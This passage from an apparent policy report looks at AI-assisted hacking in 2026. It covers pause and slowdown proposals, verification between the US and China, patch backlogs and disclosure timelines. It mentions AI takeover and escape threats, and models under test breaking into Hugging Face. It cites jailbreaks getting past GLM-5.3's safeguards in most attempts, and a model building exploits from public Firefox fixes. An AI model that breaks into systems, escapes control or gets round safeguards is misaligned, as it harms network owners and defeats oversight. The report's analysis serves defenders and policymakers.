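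The delays in the table are rough judgements based on the lags and the example above, and they apply only to models stronger than today's.

### Could the United States and China check each other?

The objection that a halt would be futile is weakest against an agreement between the United States and China, which control most of the computing power behind the strongest models. The difficulty is that the two countries don't trust each other. The blog Continuations points out that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other either. They still agreed in 1972 to limit missile launchers, which each side could count with satellites.

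Large data centres are also visible from space, and Cottier and Bye's study shows that outsiders can estimate their capacity without the owner's help. Continuations therefore suggests limiting new capacity, a coarse rule that would be easier to check than one about how the chips are used. Such a limit would slow progress but not stop it, because if methods keep improving at the same rate, the existing data centres could do the work of 2.8 times as many a year later.

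More detailed checks would need inspectors or technical monitoring of the chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would deny advanced chips to states that do not regulate frontier AI to the agency's standard. This would give countries that depend on imported chips a strong reason to join, but China will have less reason to do so as Huawei's chips improve.

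Limits on hacking ability are particularly hard to verify. The jump in that ability between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came from extra post-training, which usually needs less computing power than training a new model from scratch and would be easier to hide. Intelligence agencies also have reasons to want a model that can hack, and would not show it to foreign inspectors. A general limit on large training runs is easier to check than a ban on teaching models to hack, although it would also do far more to hold back useful work.

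The US and Chinese governments have made a small start by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The think tank IFP recommends using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them, so that a slowdown would be possible if both governments later wanted one.

In an essay about 2028, Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States first protects its lead with tighter chip controls and curbs on distillation. That could work, since a country losing a race has more reason to agree to stop it. But China might equally see an offer to freeze progress at that point as an attempt to make its disadvantage permanent.

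### Current proposals

Most of the prominent proposals from within the industry would slow development down, not stop it.

| Proposal | What it would limit | For how long | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it requests tools for slowing down | – | AI research by AI outrunning oversight |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a new frontier model to build the next | 60 to 90 days at first | AI improving itself, and attacks by uncontrolled agents |
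| OpenAI, November 2026 | Progress past agreed capability thresholds | Until safeguards are adequate | People losing control to superintelligence |
| AI Futures Project, December 2026 | AI research and development | Until an agreement with China, or until talks fail | AI takeover |
| PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Development of the most powerful AI worldwide | Until it is safe | Human extinction |

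According to Willison, the letter appeared on 28 July, signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted mechanisms for future use and were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

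Amodei went further in his second essay, calling for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block dangerous training. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve later models. He calls this a speed limit, and considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

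Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Parekh reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve.

Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of these steps in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In his model, a 60 to 90-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait delays it by about two weeks. The six-week training delay, during which other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If hacking ability were delayed as much as AI research, and doubled every 4.7 months, the longer wait would leave models' time horizons about 25 per cent shorter than otherwise, and the 14-day wait about 7 per cent shorter. Lifland warns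 that his figures are the middle of a very wide range.

He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop the car.

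OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as compatible with building smarter AI. The suggested measure is *perplexity*, or how well a model predicts text, which could easily miss a rise in hacking skill that comes from post-training. Parekh notes that the proposal also lacks an enforcer. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

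Several groups want to halt development. PauseAI, a campaign group, calls for an international pause on training the most powerful systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit some research. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, gathered more than 50,000 signatures in 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

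### Hacking is rarely the main reason

Hacking is central to only one of these proposals, Amodei's, though he lists it after the danger of AI improving itself. The others rest mainly on the fear that people will lose control of AI. The two concerns overlap, because an AI would probably have to break into computers to escape human control, but a measure designed for one danger may do little about the other.

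Amodei's waiting period limits what a company may do with a new model in its own research, but not whether it may sell the model. AI Futures Project notes that such a rule would probably lead companies to release models to the public before using them for research. The project sees this as an advantage because society would get to know each model sooner, but attackers might also get the model sooner. A company that had to spend all its computing power on customers would also have a strong incentive to find more of them.

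A slowdown in training would therefore reduce the harm from hacking only if it came with limits on release. Anthropic's decision to hold back new models until its safeguards improve is better suited to reducing that harm than its 14-day wait, although both are voluntary.

### Regulatory capture

White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep competitors out. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that audits and assessments are fixed costs that big companies can afford but that don't work for the many small custom models businesses are building.

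He had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his prediction that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. More start-ups will cross it as chips get cheaper, and better methods could also produce dangerous models that fall below it.

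But Sacks also said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Amodei's November framework covers only companies at or near the frontier, and it sets thresholds for blocking a model by what the model can do rather than by the computing power behind it. These thresholds avoid the problem of a fixed number, but they require somebody to run reliable tests.

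According to VandeHei and Allen, AI safety advocates reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially those that anyone can download and change. This argument is only partly convincing for hacking, because the open-weight models that worry evaluators most come from large, well-funded companies. A rule could cover those models without affecting a business that adapts a small model for its own accounts.

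Parts of Amodei's plan are also hard to explain as self-interest. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the rules should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to protect itself would more likely ask for a single weak national standard and immunity from lawsuits. The plan could still favour Anthropic over smaller rivals. That would be a reason to design the rules differently, but it is irrelevant to whether a slowdown would delay dangerous capabilities.

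Saunders reports that in September Sacks told the leading companies to slow down if they wanted to, since they are the frontier, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. That is fair as far as each company's own training is concerned, but it doesn't address a company that refuses to slow down, which is why Amodei wants a law. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had not passed one, and the only slowdown in force was voluntary.

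## How much protection does mitigation give?

No binding slowdown is in force, so societies have to rely mainly on mitigation against AI-assisted attacks. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks British officials had seen by November 2026. But many organisations don't follow it, and AI now finds flaws much faster than people fix them. By 2 November, software maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

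### The case for mitigation

Any restriction on a model loses its value once a rival catches up, so Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn see defence as the only lasting protection. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, generalised this idea in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A new AI capability is at first so expensive that only a few companies have it, then gets cheaper until many people can afford it. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", which for hacking is the preparation window. She argues that governments should use this time to make society more resilient rather than try to keep the capability scarce for ever.

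Bernardi and colleagues write in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that societies can try to avoid harmful uses of a capability, defend against them, or remedy the damage afterwards. For example, the police can arrest hackers, a software company can patch a flaw, and a hospital can restore its records from a backup.

A patch protects against everyone who would have used the flaw, including criminals with an open-weight model, a spy agency with a secret one, and people who use no AI. It also works without anyone else's cooperation. A hospital that updates its computers is safer even if no other hospital does, whereas a company that halts alone achieves very little. Even if the danger from AI turns out to be overstated, spending on defence will still have prevented ordinary attacks.

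The main weakness of this strategy is its short buffer. AISI put the lag of open-weight models at 4 to 7 months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but that attackers now have models comparable to Mythos Preview. How well mitigation works therefore depends on how much people can repair in a few months.

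### From a flaw to a protected computer

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes, tests, releases and installs a fix. If any step fails, the computer stays vulnerable, and the defender has to catch the intruder or recover from the attack.

| Step | What AI speeds up | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Searching large amounts of code | Checking that each finding is real |
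| Write the fix | Drafting a patch | Maintainers' time to review it |
| Test the fix | Writing and running tests | Fragile systems that must not stop |
| Ship the fix | Preparing a release | Release schedules |
| Install the fix | Working out which machines need it | Old equipment, too few staff, fear of outages |
| Detect an intruder | Sorting through logs and alarms | Decisions that a person has to answer for |
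| Recover | Reconstructing what happened | Missing backups and lack of practice |

AI helps most with reading and writing code, and much less with the steps that change a live system, where a mistake can do damage.

### Finding flaws

AI was already good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. In March 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it had fixed in all of 2025.

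Glasswing's partners have since found more than 10,000 serious flaws. OpenAI has a similar initiative, Patch the Planet. Ji and Lohn write in CyberScoop that the two programmes aim to strengthen critical infrastructure providers and open-source libraries, the shared code used to build other software.

Outsiders can measure only part of this work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find flaws in their own products and quietly fix them, the fixes don't appear in any public count. Anthropic does publish figures for the open-source software that it searches itself. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

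| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed about 17 per cent of the possible flaws. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says a lack of capacity has so far kept it from reporting many flaws it knows to be real. To get around this, it sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms.

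### Getting flaws fixed

The backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. According to figures relayed in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and maintainers had patched 97. Over the next 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws and maintainers kept patching at the same rate, clearing the backlog would take almost four years.

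That is probably too pessimistic, because some of the reports are recent, some are wrong, and some describe flaws too minor to be worth fixing. Larger projects can also move much faster. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But users still have to install a patch after a maintainer releases it, and Anthropic does not know how many people have installed these patches.

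VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and calls the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen compared the two sets of figures and found that the 217 are findings that Anthropic's public register marks as "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The higher number is the better measure of how many flaws are gone.

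VulnCheck also notes that Anthropic marked about 1,650 findings in its register as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the duplicates show that Claude often reports the same flaw twice. They provide no evidence for VulnCheck's inference that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first.

Attackers have used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the flaws are of little use to attackers. Some probably are, since Claude tends to overrate severity. According to an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. But a successful programme would also produce a low number, because defenders would fix flaws before attackers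 learned of them.

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that maintainers had patched so few flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has partly addressed the lack of details by publishing a digital fingerprint of the details of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once it publishes the details themselves, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. Outsiders have to wait until then, and they can't check the partners' private work at all.

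### The burden on maintainers

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a false report takes time they could have spent on a real flaw. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Protection depends heavily on checking the findings first, as shown by curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Cornelißen reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview in May. After hours of work, only one proved to be a real flaw, and its severity was low. Of 34 later reports that VulnCheck counted, curl rejected 19, confirmed 6 as low-severity and had yet to assess 9. About a quarter of the reports it had assessed therefore described a real flaw, compared with 94 per cent of the findings that Anthropic's outside firms reviewed.

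The two rates measure different things. Anthropic's firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainer doesn't think it worth fixing, and curl's developers have already searched their code thoroughly. The later reports also came from OSS Scanner, a service that skips human review. Kovacs (2026) explains in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that the scanner sends unreviewed reports only to projects that ask for them. A well-staffed project may prefer to get reports sooner even if they are less reliable, but a project with one tired volunteer probably won't.

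Cornelißen's own project, by contrast, checks every finding and attaches evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. Maintainers have fixed 96 of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects, or 80 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic reported have been fixed, although that amounts to 629 fixes. Careful checking seems to get a larger share of reports fixed, but someone would have to pay for the checkers to do this for thousands of flaws.

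### How long should a flaw stay secret?

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maintainer privately and publish the details after a set period. The secrecy gives the maintainer time to fix the flaw, and the deadline discourages delay. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces much shorter deadlines for flaws reported from January 2027.

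| Situation | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high-severity or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Sharing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Under the old limits, a maintainer had up to 90 days to patch a serious flaw, and users then had another 45 days to install the patch before Anthropic shared the full details. If open-weight models trail frontier models by four months, one could have found the flaw before those 135 days ended. The new limits total 60 days.

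Anthropic's reason for the change is that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to turn up in another model's search. If the chance that an attacker finds a given flaw is r in each month, the chance that it happens within n months is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

If r, the monthly chance that an attacker rediscovers a flaw, is 5 per cent, a flaw left unpatched for three months has a 14 per cent chance of reaching an attacker, and if r is 30 per cent, the chance is 66 per cent. Anthropic says that rediscovery is rising but gives no rate, so these numbers only illustrate why the old three-month deadline could become dangerous.

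A shorter deadline helps only if it leads to faster patches. If a maintainer can't meet it, attackers can learn about the flaw from its publication before a patch exists. With thousands of reported flaws still unpatched, this is a serious risk. Anthropic tries to reduce it by including a suggested patch with its reports where possible, and by agreeing on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. It will also negotiate the timing for flaws that take longer to fix, including those in critical infrastructure and those that require a change to a shared technical standard. As a result, the systems whose failure would do the most harm may stay vulnerable the longest.

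### When the fix itself helps attackers

Publishing a fix also reveals where the flaw was. Attackers have always been able to study a fix and attack people who haven't installed it, but this used to take scarce expertise. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether an open-weight model could now do this work.

Mozilla publishes Firefox's code, including security fixes that it has not yet shipped to users. Epoch's researchers gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model produced a working exploit for each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit let a website copy a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt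 took 12 hours.

No provider's safeguards stopped the work, although the researchers had described it only as a security exercise. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, but Epoch's experience is consistent with their finding.

The test has some limits. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, much of it on preparation and early trials, so a beginner could not have started with $1,000. The exploits for the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, whose 27 October patch should make similar attacks harder. The same approach failed against Google Chrome after about $100,000 of attempts. Ament and colleagues don't find this failure very reassuring, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight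 model might succeed.

Keeping source code secret gives less protection than one might expect. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built full exploits from 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and from a similar share, 8 of 18, for Firefox, which is open source. Nobody has shown that open-weight models can build such exploits for Windows, but Epoch expects these models to improve.

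Maintainers can shrink this part of the patch gap by releasing more often. Suppose a project publishes fixes evenly through the week and ships them all in a weekly update. The average fix is then public for three and a half days before users can get it. If an attacker needs x days to build an exploit, the share of fixes that leave enough time is:

1 − x/7

| Time needed to build the exploit | Weekly release | Daily release |
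|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 93% | 50% |
| 2 days | 71% | none |

Firefox and Chrome already update weekly. Epoch suggests keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. That would close this window almost completely, but it is hard to arrange for projects developed entirely in public. Neither measure helps people who don't install the update.

### Installing fixes on systems that cannot stop

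Power stations and hospital networks do not update themselves the way browsers do. Ji and Lohn describe critical infrastructure as fragile, understaffed and unable to pause operations. A faulty patch there can cause the same outage as an attack.

David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He argues that automated tools are good at tasks with a clear signal of success. Attackers get that signal because an exploit either works or it doesn't, but defensive work often has no equivalent. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, while a wrong defensive action can shut down the defender's own business. Chismon says a company's directors might see little difference between an attack and a botched defence, except that they can confront the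 person responsible for the latter. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

The NCSC suggests judging each automated action by how far it reaches, how much damage it could do, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether anyone can undo it. By these tests, an AI agent can safely summarise reports of new threats for human analysts, but it should not rewrite a hospital's firewall rules on its own. Britain is building Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon says making such actions safe enough is an unsolved problem, and organisations can't wait for a solution.

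Kovacs reports that Anthropic has enlisted 11 firms in a programme to bring Claude to defenders of industrial equipment. Better advice may help owners decide which old controllers to disconnect, but it will not replace a twenty-year-old controller that nobody makes patches for any more.

An organisation can gain a lot of protection by disconnecting machines from the internet. Suppose attackers can reach n of its machines, and each has a 99 per cent chance of getting an urgent patch in time. The chance that all of them do is 0.99^n, which is about 5 per cent for 300 machines and 74 per cent for 30. To reach 74 per cent with all 300 still exposed, each machine would need a 99.9 per cent chance of being patched in time. This calculation treats each machine as independent. In reality, one neglected department may miss all its updates at once, which makes it even more useful to know which machines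 are exposed.

### Proving that a flaw is not there

Finding and fixing flaws one at a time never shows that none are left, but *formal verification* can rule out some kinds of flaw. Someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as never writing to memory it should not touch, and another program checks every step of the proof.

Proofs like this have traditionally taken a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI could reduce that work because the checking program rejects any faulty step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

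These proofs don't lose value as attackers' models improve, because no model can find a flaw that isn't there. That makes formal verification the most durable mitigation available. But a proof covers only the property someone chose to state, and only under certain assumptions. If it assumes that a program's input stays below a set size, a larger input could still crash the program. A great deal of software would also need to be covered, since Anthropic alone has reported flaws in 680 open-source projects.

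A proof also doesn't protect against attacks that don't need a software flaw, since even perfectly verified software lets in someone who has the right password. Martin reports that in most of the summer's break-ins by models under test, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

### Catching intruders and recovering

Defenders don't have to stop every attack at the first layer of defence. Suppose an attacker must get past three independent layers, each of which fails 20 per cent of the time. The attacker then succeeds in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of attempts. If AI multiplied the number of attempts by eight, the defender could keep the number of successful attacks unchanged by halving each layer's failure rate to 10 per cent, which would be hard but not hopeless.

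Real layers of defence are not fully independent. A model that is better at getting past a login page will probably also be better at moving through the network behind it, so all the layers weaken together. Adding a layer that relies on a different kind of advantage, such as watching for unusual behaviour, is therefore worth more than adding another of the same type.

Maschmeyer thinks AI will help defenders most with detection. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, he predicts that attackers will briefly benefit from defenders' slow adoption of AI, but that defenders will then gain a lasting advantage. AI is good at recognising patterns, and security companies have huge amounts of data from their customers' networks to train it on. His main example is Hugging Face, which he says detected OpenAI's models almost instantly with the help of its own AI agents.

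That description is hard to reconcile with his figure of 17,600 actions over four days, which suggests that the models could do a great deal before anyone stopped them. But the noise did help expose them. Maschmeyer also suggests exploiting AI agents' weaknesses with decoy systems that mislead them and waste their computing budget. Decoys would be most useful against attackers who leave an agent to work alone.

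Maschmeyer and Chismon disagree less than their headlines suggest. Maschmeyer mostly describes how well AI can detect intruders, and Chismon describes how far anyone can trust it to act on what it detects. A company could let AI read every log today and still need a person to decide whether to disconnect a server. If nobody is on duty to make that decision, faster detection helps little.

Recovery matters most when all other defenses have failed. Ji and Lohn want leaders to measure how exposed they are, test how their systems perform under attack, and shorten their recovery time. They think AI companies can help find flaws and write patches, but that the government should coordinate the response to attacks. The US government has instead cut resources at CISA, the agency responsible for much of this work. AI companies have filled part of the gap, though they have more reason to protect their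 reputations and their own suppliers than every town's water system.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the *offence–defence balance*. Lohn warns against treating it as a single quantity. It can mean how tempting an attack is, how much each side has to spend, how much damage attacks do, or how much pressure one country can put on another. He had previously found that estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differed by a factor of a million. He therefore asks how AI will shift the balance, without judging which side had the advantage before.

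His review collects nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do. The evidence from 2026 bears most directly on these six:

| Argument | Side it favours | How AI seems to be changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack takes time | Defence | Weaker, because models finish whole attacks in hours |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defence | Weaker, because one attacker can run many agents |
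| Defenders can observe their networks | Defence | Stronger, because AI can read far more of the logs |
| Defenders determine the digital terrain | Defence | Stronger where they remove flaws or disconnect machines |
| Attackers choose whom to strike | Offence | Stronger, because searching for weak targets is cheap |
| Defence requires reliability | Offence | Stronger, because attackers can tolerate their agents' mistakes |

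The largest change so far is probably that defenders have less time to respond, since a security team that works only on weekdays could now miss an entire attack. Defenders can run many agents too, but their agents must be reliable, which limits what they can let them do. Attackers don't have this limit unless they need to stay hidden.

Defenders' improvements depend on money and effort. A large bank can pay people to watch its network at all hours, rebuild its most exposed systems and use AI to read its logs. A small company can't afford most of this, and cheap automated searches make it more likely that an attacker will find it. Lohn concludes that no single answer covers the whole subject, but the evidence suggests that the gap between targets will widen over the next year or two. AI will probably help attackers against organisations that patch slowly and have nobody on watch, while organisations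 that can use it well may stay as safe as they are now or even become safer. Maschmeyer's lasting advantage for defence could still arrive, but only if smaller organisations get the same tools, which he recommends.

### What the NCSC advised in November and December

The NCSC gave its favourable verdict on good practice on 24 November. Martin reports that it also stressed that AI had not made established methods obsolete, but had left less room for error for organisations that neglect the basics. The agency blames years of underinvestment, saying that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now uncover.

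NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells every organisation to reassess its risk. It came out on the day AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice to technical staff, which is to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours.

The two statements are consistent because they are about different attackers. The November statement describes criminals who used cheap open-weight models and old flaws, while the December one is about what the best closed-weight models can do. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach that level in 2027. Good practice was not enough in the test, where the models took over a reasonably well-secured network, though nobody was there to respond to alarms. As stronger models spread, basic measures will therefore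 probably prevent a smaller share of attacks, and human or automated response will matter more.

Patching within hours also conflicts with the careful testing that Chismon, and Ji and Lohn, consider essential. Rushed patches seem to have caused some of November's outages in the US. An organisation can ease the conflict by exposing so few machines that it can prepare, test and, if necessary, reverse an urgent update on each of them. It can update the rest more slowly, behind other defences. An organisation that needs 18 months to replace an old network will not finish before the models the NCSC is worried about become widely available. Until then, it will have to disconnect the systems it can, monitor the rest, and practise working without any of them.

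## Does relying on mitigation make people complacent?

Relying on mitigation could make people less willing to limit AI's offensive cyber capabilities and less careful about defending against them, but there is little direct evidence on whether it has. Studies of car safety and climate policy mostly find that ordinary people become only slightly more careless, if at all, when they get protection or hear about a remedy. AI developers may react more strongly. Some now hold models back until their safeguards are good enough, so better safeguards lead to more releases.

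### The objection

The complacency objection consists of two claims. The first is that people who believe they can manage the harm from AI hacking will be less willing to limit the capability behind it. The second is that they will also put less effort into managing the harm, because they assume somebody has it under control. Either could be true without the other. A government might spend heavily on defence and never consider a slowdown, or favour a slowdown and leave its hospitals' computers unpatched.

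Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, has raised a similar worry about cyber security in general. He argues that it should not be treated simply as a risk to be managed, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. In the year to May 2026, the NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers, and it linked about 75 per cent of them to states.

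Accepting more risk is not always complacent. If a safeguard prevents nearly all the harm a model could do, releasing the model may be sensible. Accepting the risk is complacent if people overestimate the safeguard or ignore harm that falls on someone else.

### How complacency could set in

People may take more risk when they feel protected, which researchers call *risk compensation*. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a possible example. The company released the model despite its "Critical" rating because it judged the new safeguards adequate, and it would presumably have waited longer without them. If so, safeguards affect what developers release, but this doesn't show that the release made people less safe overall.

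People can also mistake a quiet period for proof of safety. On 22 September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC later dated a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks to September, so it would have been premature to conclude that the danger was exaggerated. Lambert disagrees with those who predicted a catastrophe, and none is publicly known to have happened since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but that is also weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10 per cent a month, eight months would pass without one 43 per cent of the time (0.9^8).

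Defenders may plan around the models they know. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). For example, a company that relied on AI attack tools staying as easy to detect as they are now would be vulnerable once somebody built one that was harder to detect.

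Governments may do less when companies do more. Ji and Lohn, writing in CyberScoop, give the example of the US cyber agency CISA, where cuts left a gap that company programmes such as Project Glasswing partly filled. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that CISA has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and that an executive order on testing AI models' cyber capabilities does not say how the agency will find staff for its role.

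The cuts began more than a year before Glasswing, so Glasswing can't have caused them, though it could still make them easier to tolerate. But by May 2026 CISA's acting director was planning to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles, so the company programmes had not removed all the pressure to rebuild.

Governments could also place the burden on the wrong people. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI and the firms that adapt it for particular uses. In the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the adapting firms can backfire, while appropriate rules for both the developer and those firms improve safety and performance. This is a reason to doubt a policy that places heavy requirements on hospitals and water companies but none on AI developers, although the model isn't about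 hacking.

### When more safety work leads to more danger

*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows in a simple model how safety work could backfire. Other people do an amount of safety work S, and a developer then chooses how capable to make its AI, C. The chance of avoiding disaster is:

P = e^(−C/S)

More capability lowers this chance and more safety work raises it. The developer values a disaster at zero and any other outcome at C + k, where k is how much it prefers a world without the AI to a disaster. It therefore chooses C to maximise:

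e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

If S is greater than k, the developer's best choice is C = S − k, so the developer adds one unit of capability for each extra unit of safety work. The chance of avoiding disaster is then e^(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as safety work increases when k is positive. The table uses k = 1.

| Safety work (S) | Capability the developer chooses | Chance of avoiding disaster | Chance if capability had stayed at 1 |
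|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

The essay does not claim that real developers behave this way, and other formulas would give other results. Much depends on whether developers are already holding back. A developer that is going as fast as it can has no restraint to give up, so safety work only helps. In a reply to a comment, the author guessed that AI developers were not yet holding back much, but that this could well change as AI became more valuable and more dangerous.

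By late 2026, Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved, so better safeguards will, by design, lead to new releases. If the new safeguards let through half as much misuse as the old ones, people will be safer only if the remaining misuse is, on average, less than twice as damaging as before. Someone would have to estimate both the amount of misuse and the damage it does before each release, and the damage is very hard to estimate for a model that few people have used.

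*AI Safety* (2024) makes the more radical argument that merely postponing an AI system's first failure does harm if the system is sure to fail eventually and failures get worse as it becomes more powerful. It compares AI to a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk on her hands lets her climb higher, so she falls from a more dangerous height.

Some of this fits the events of 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to tighten its security and helped persuade Dario Amodei that AI development should slow down. If slightly better safeguards had prevented it, the first such break-in might have involved a stronger model and done more damage. But the comparison fits patching badly, because a patch removes a flaw whichever model comes next and so does more than postpone the harm.

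### Did safer cars lead to worse driving?

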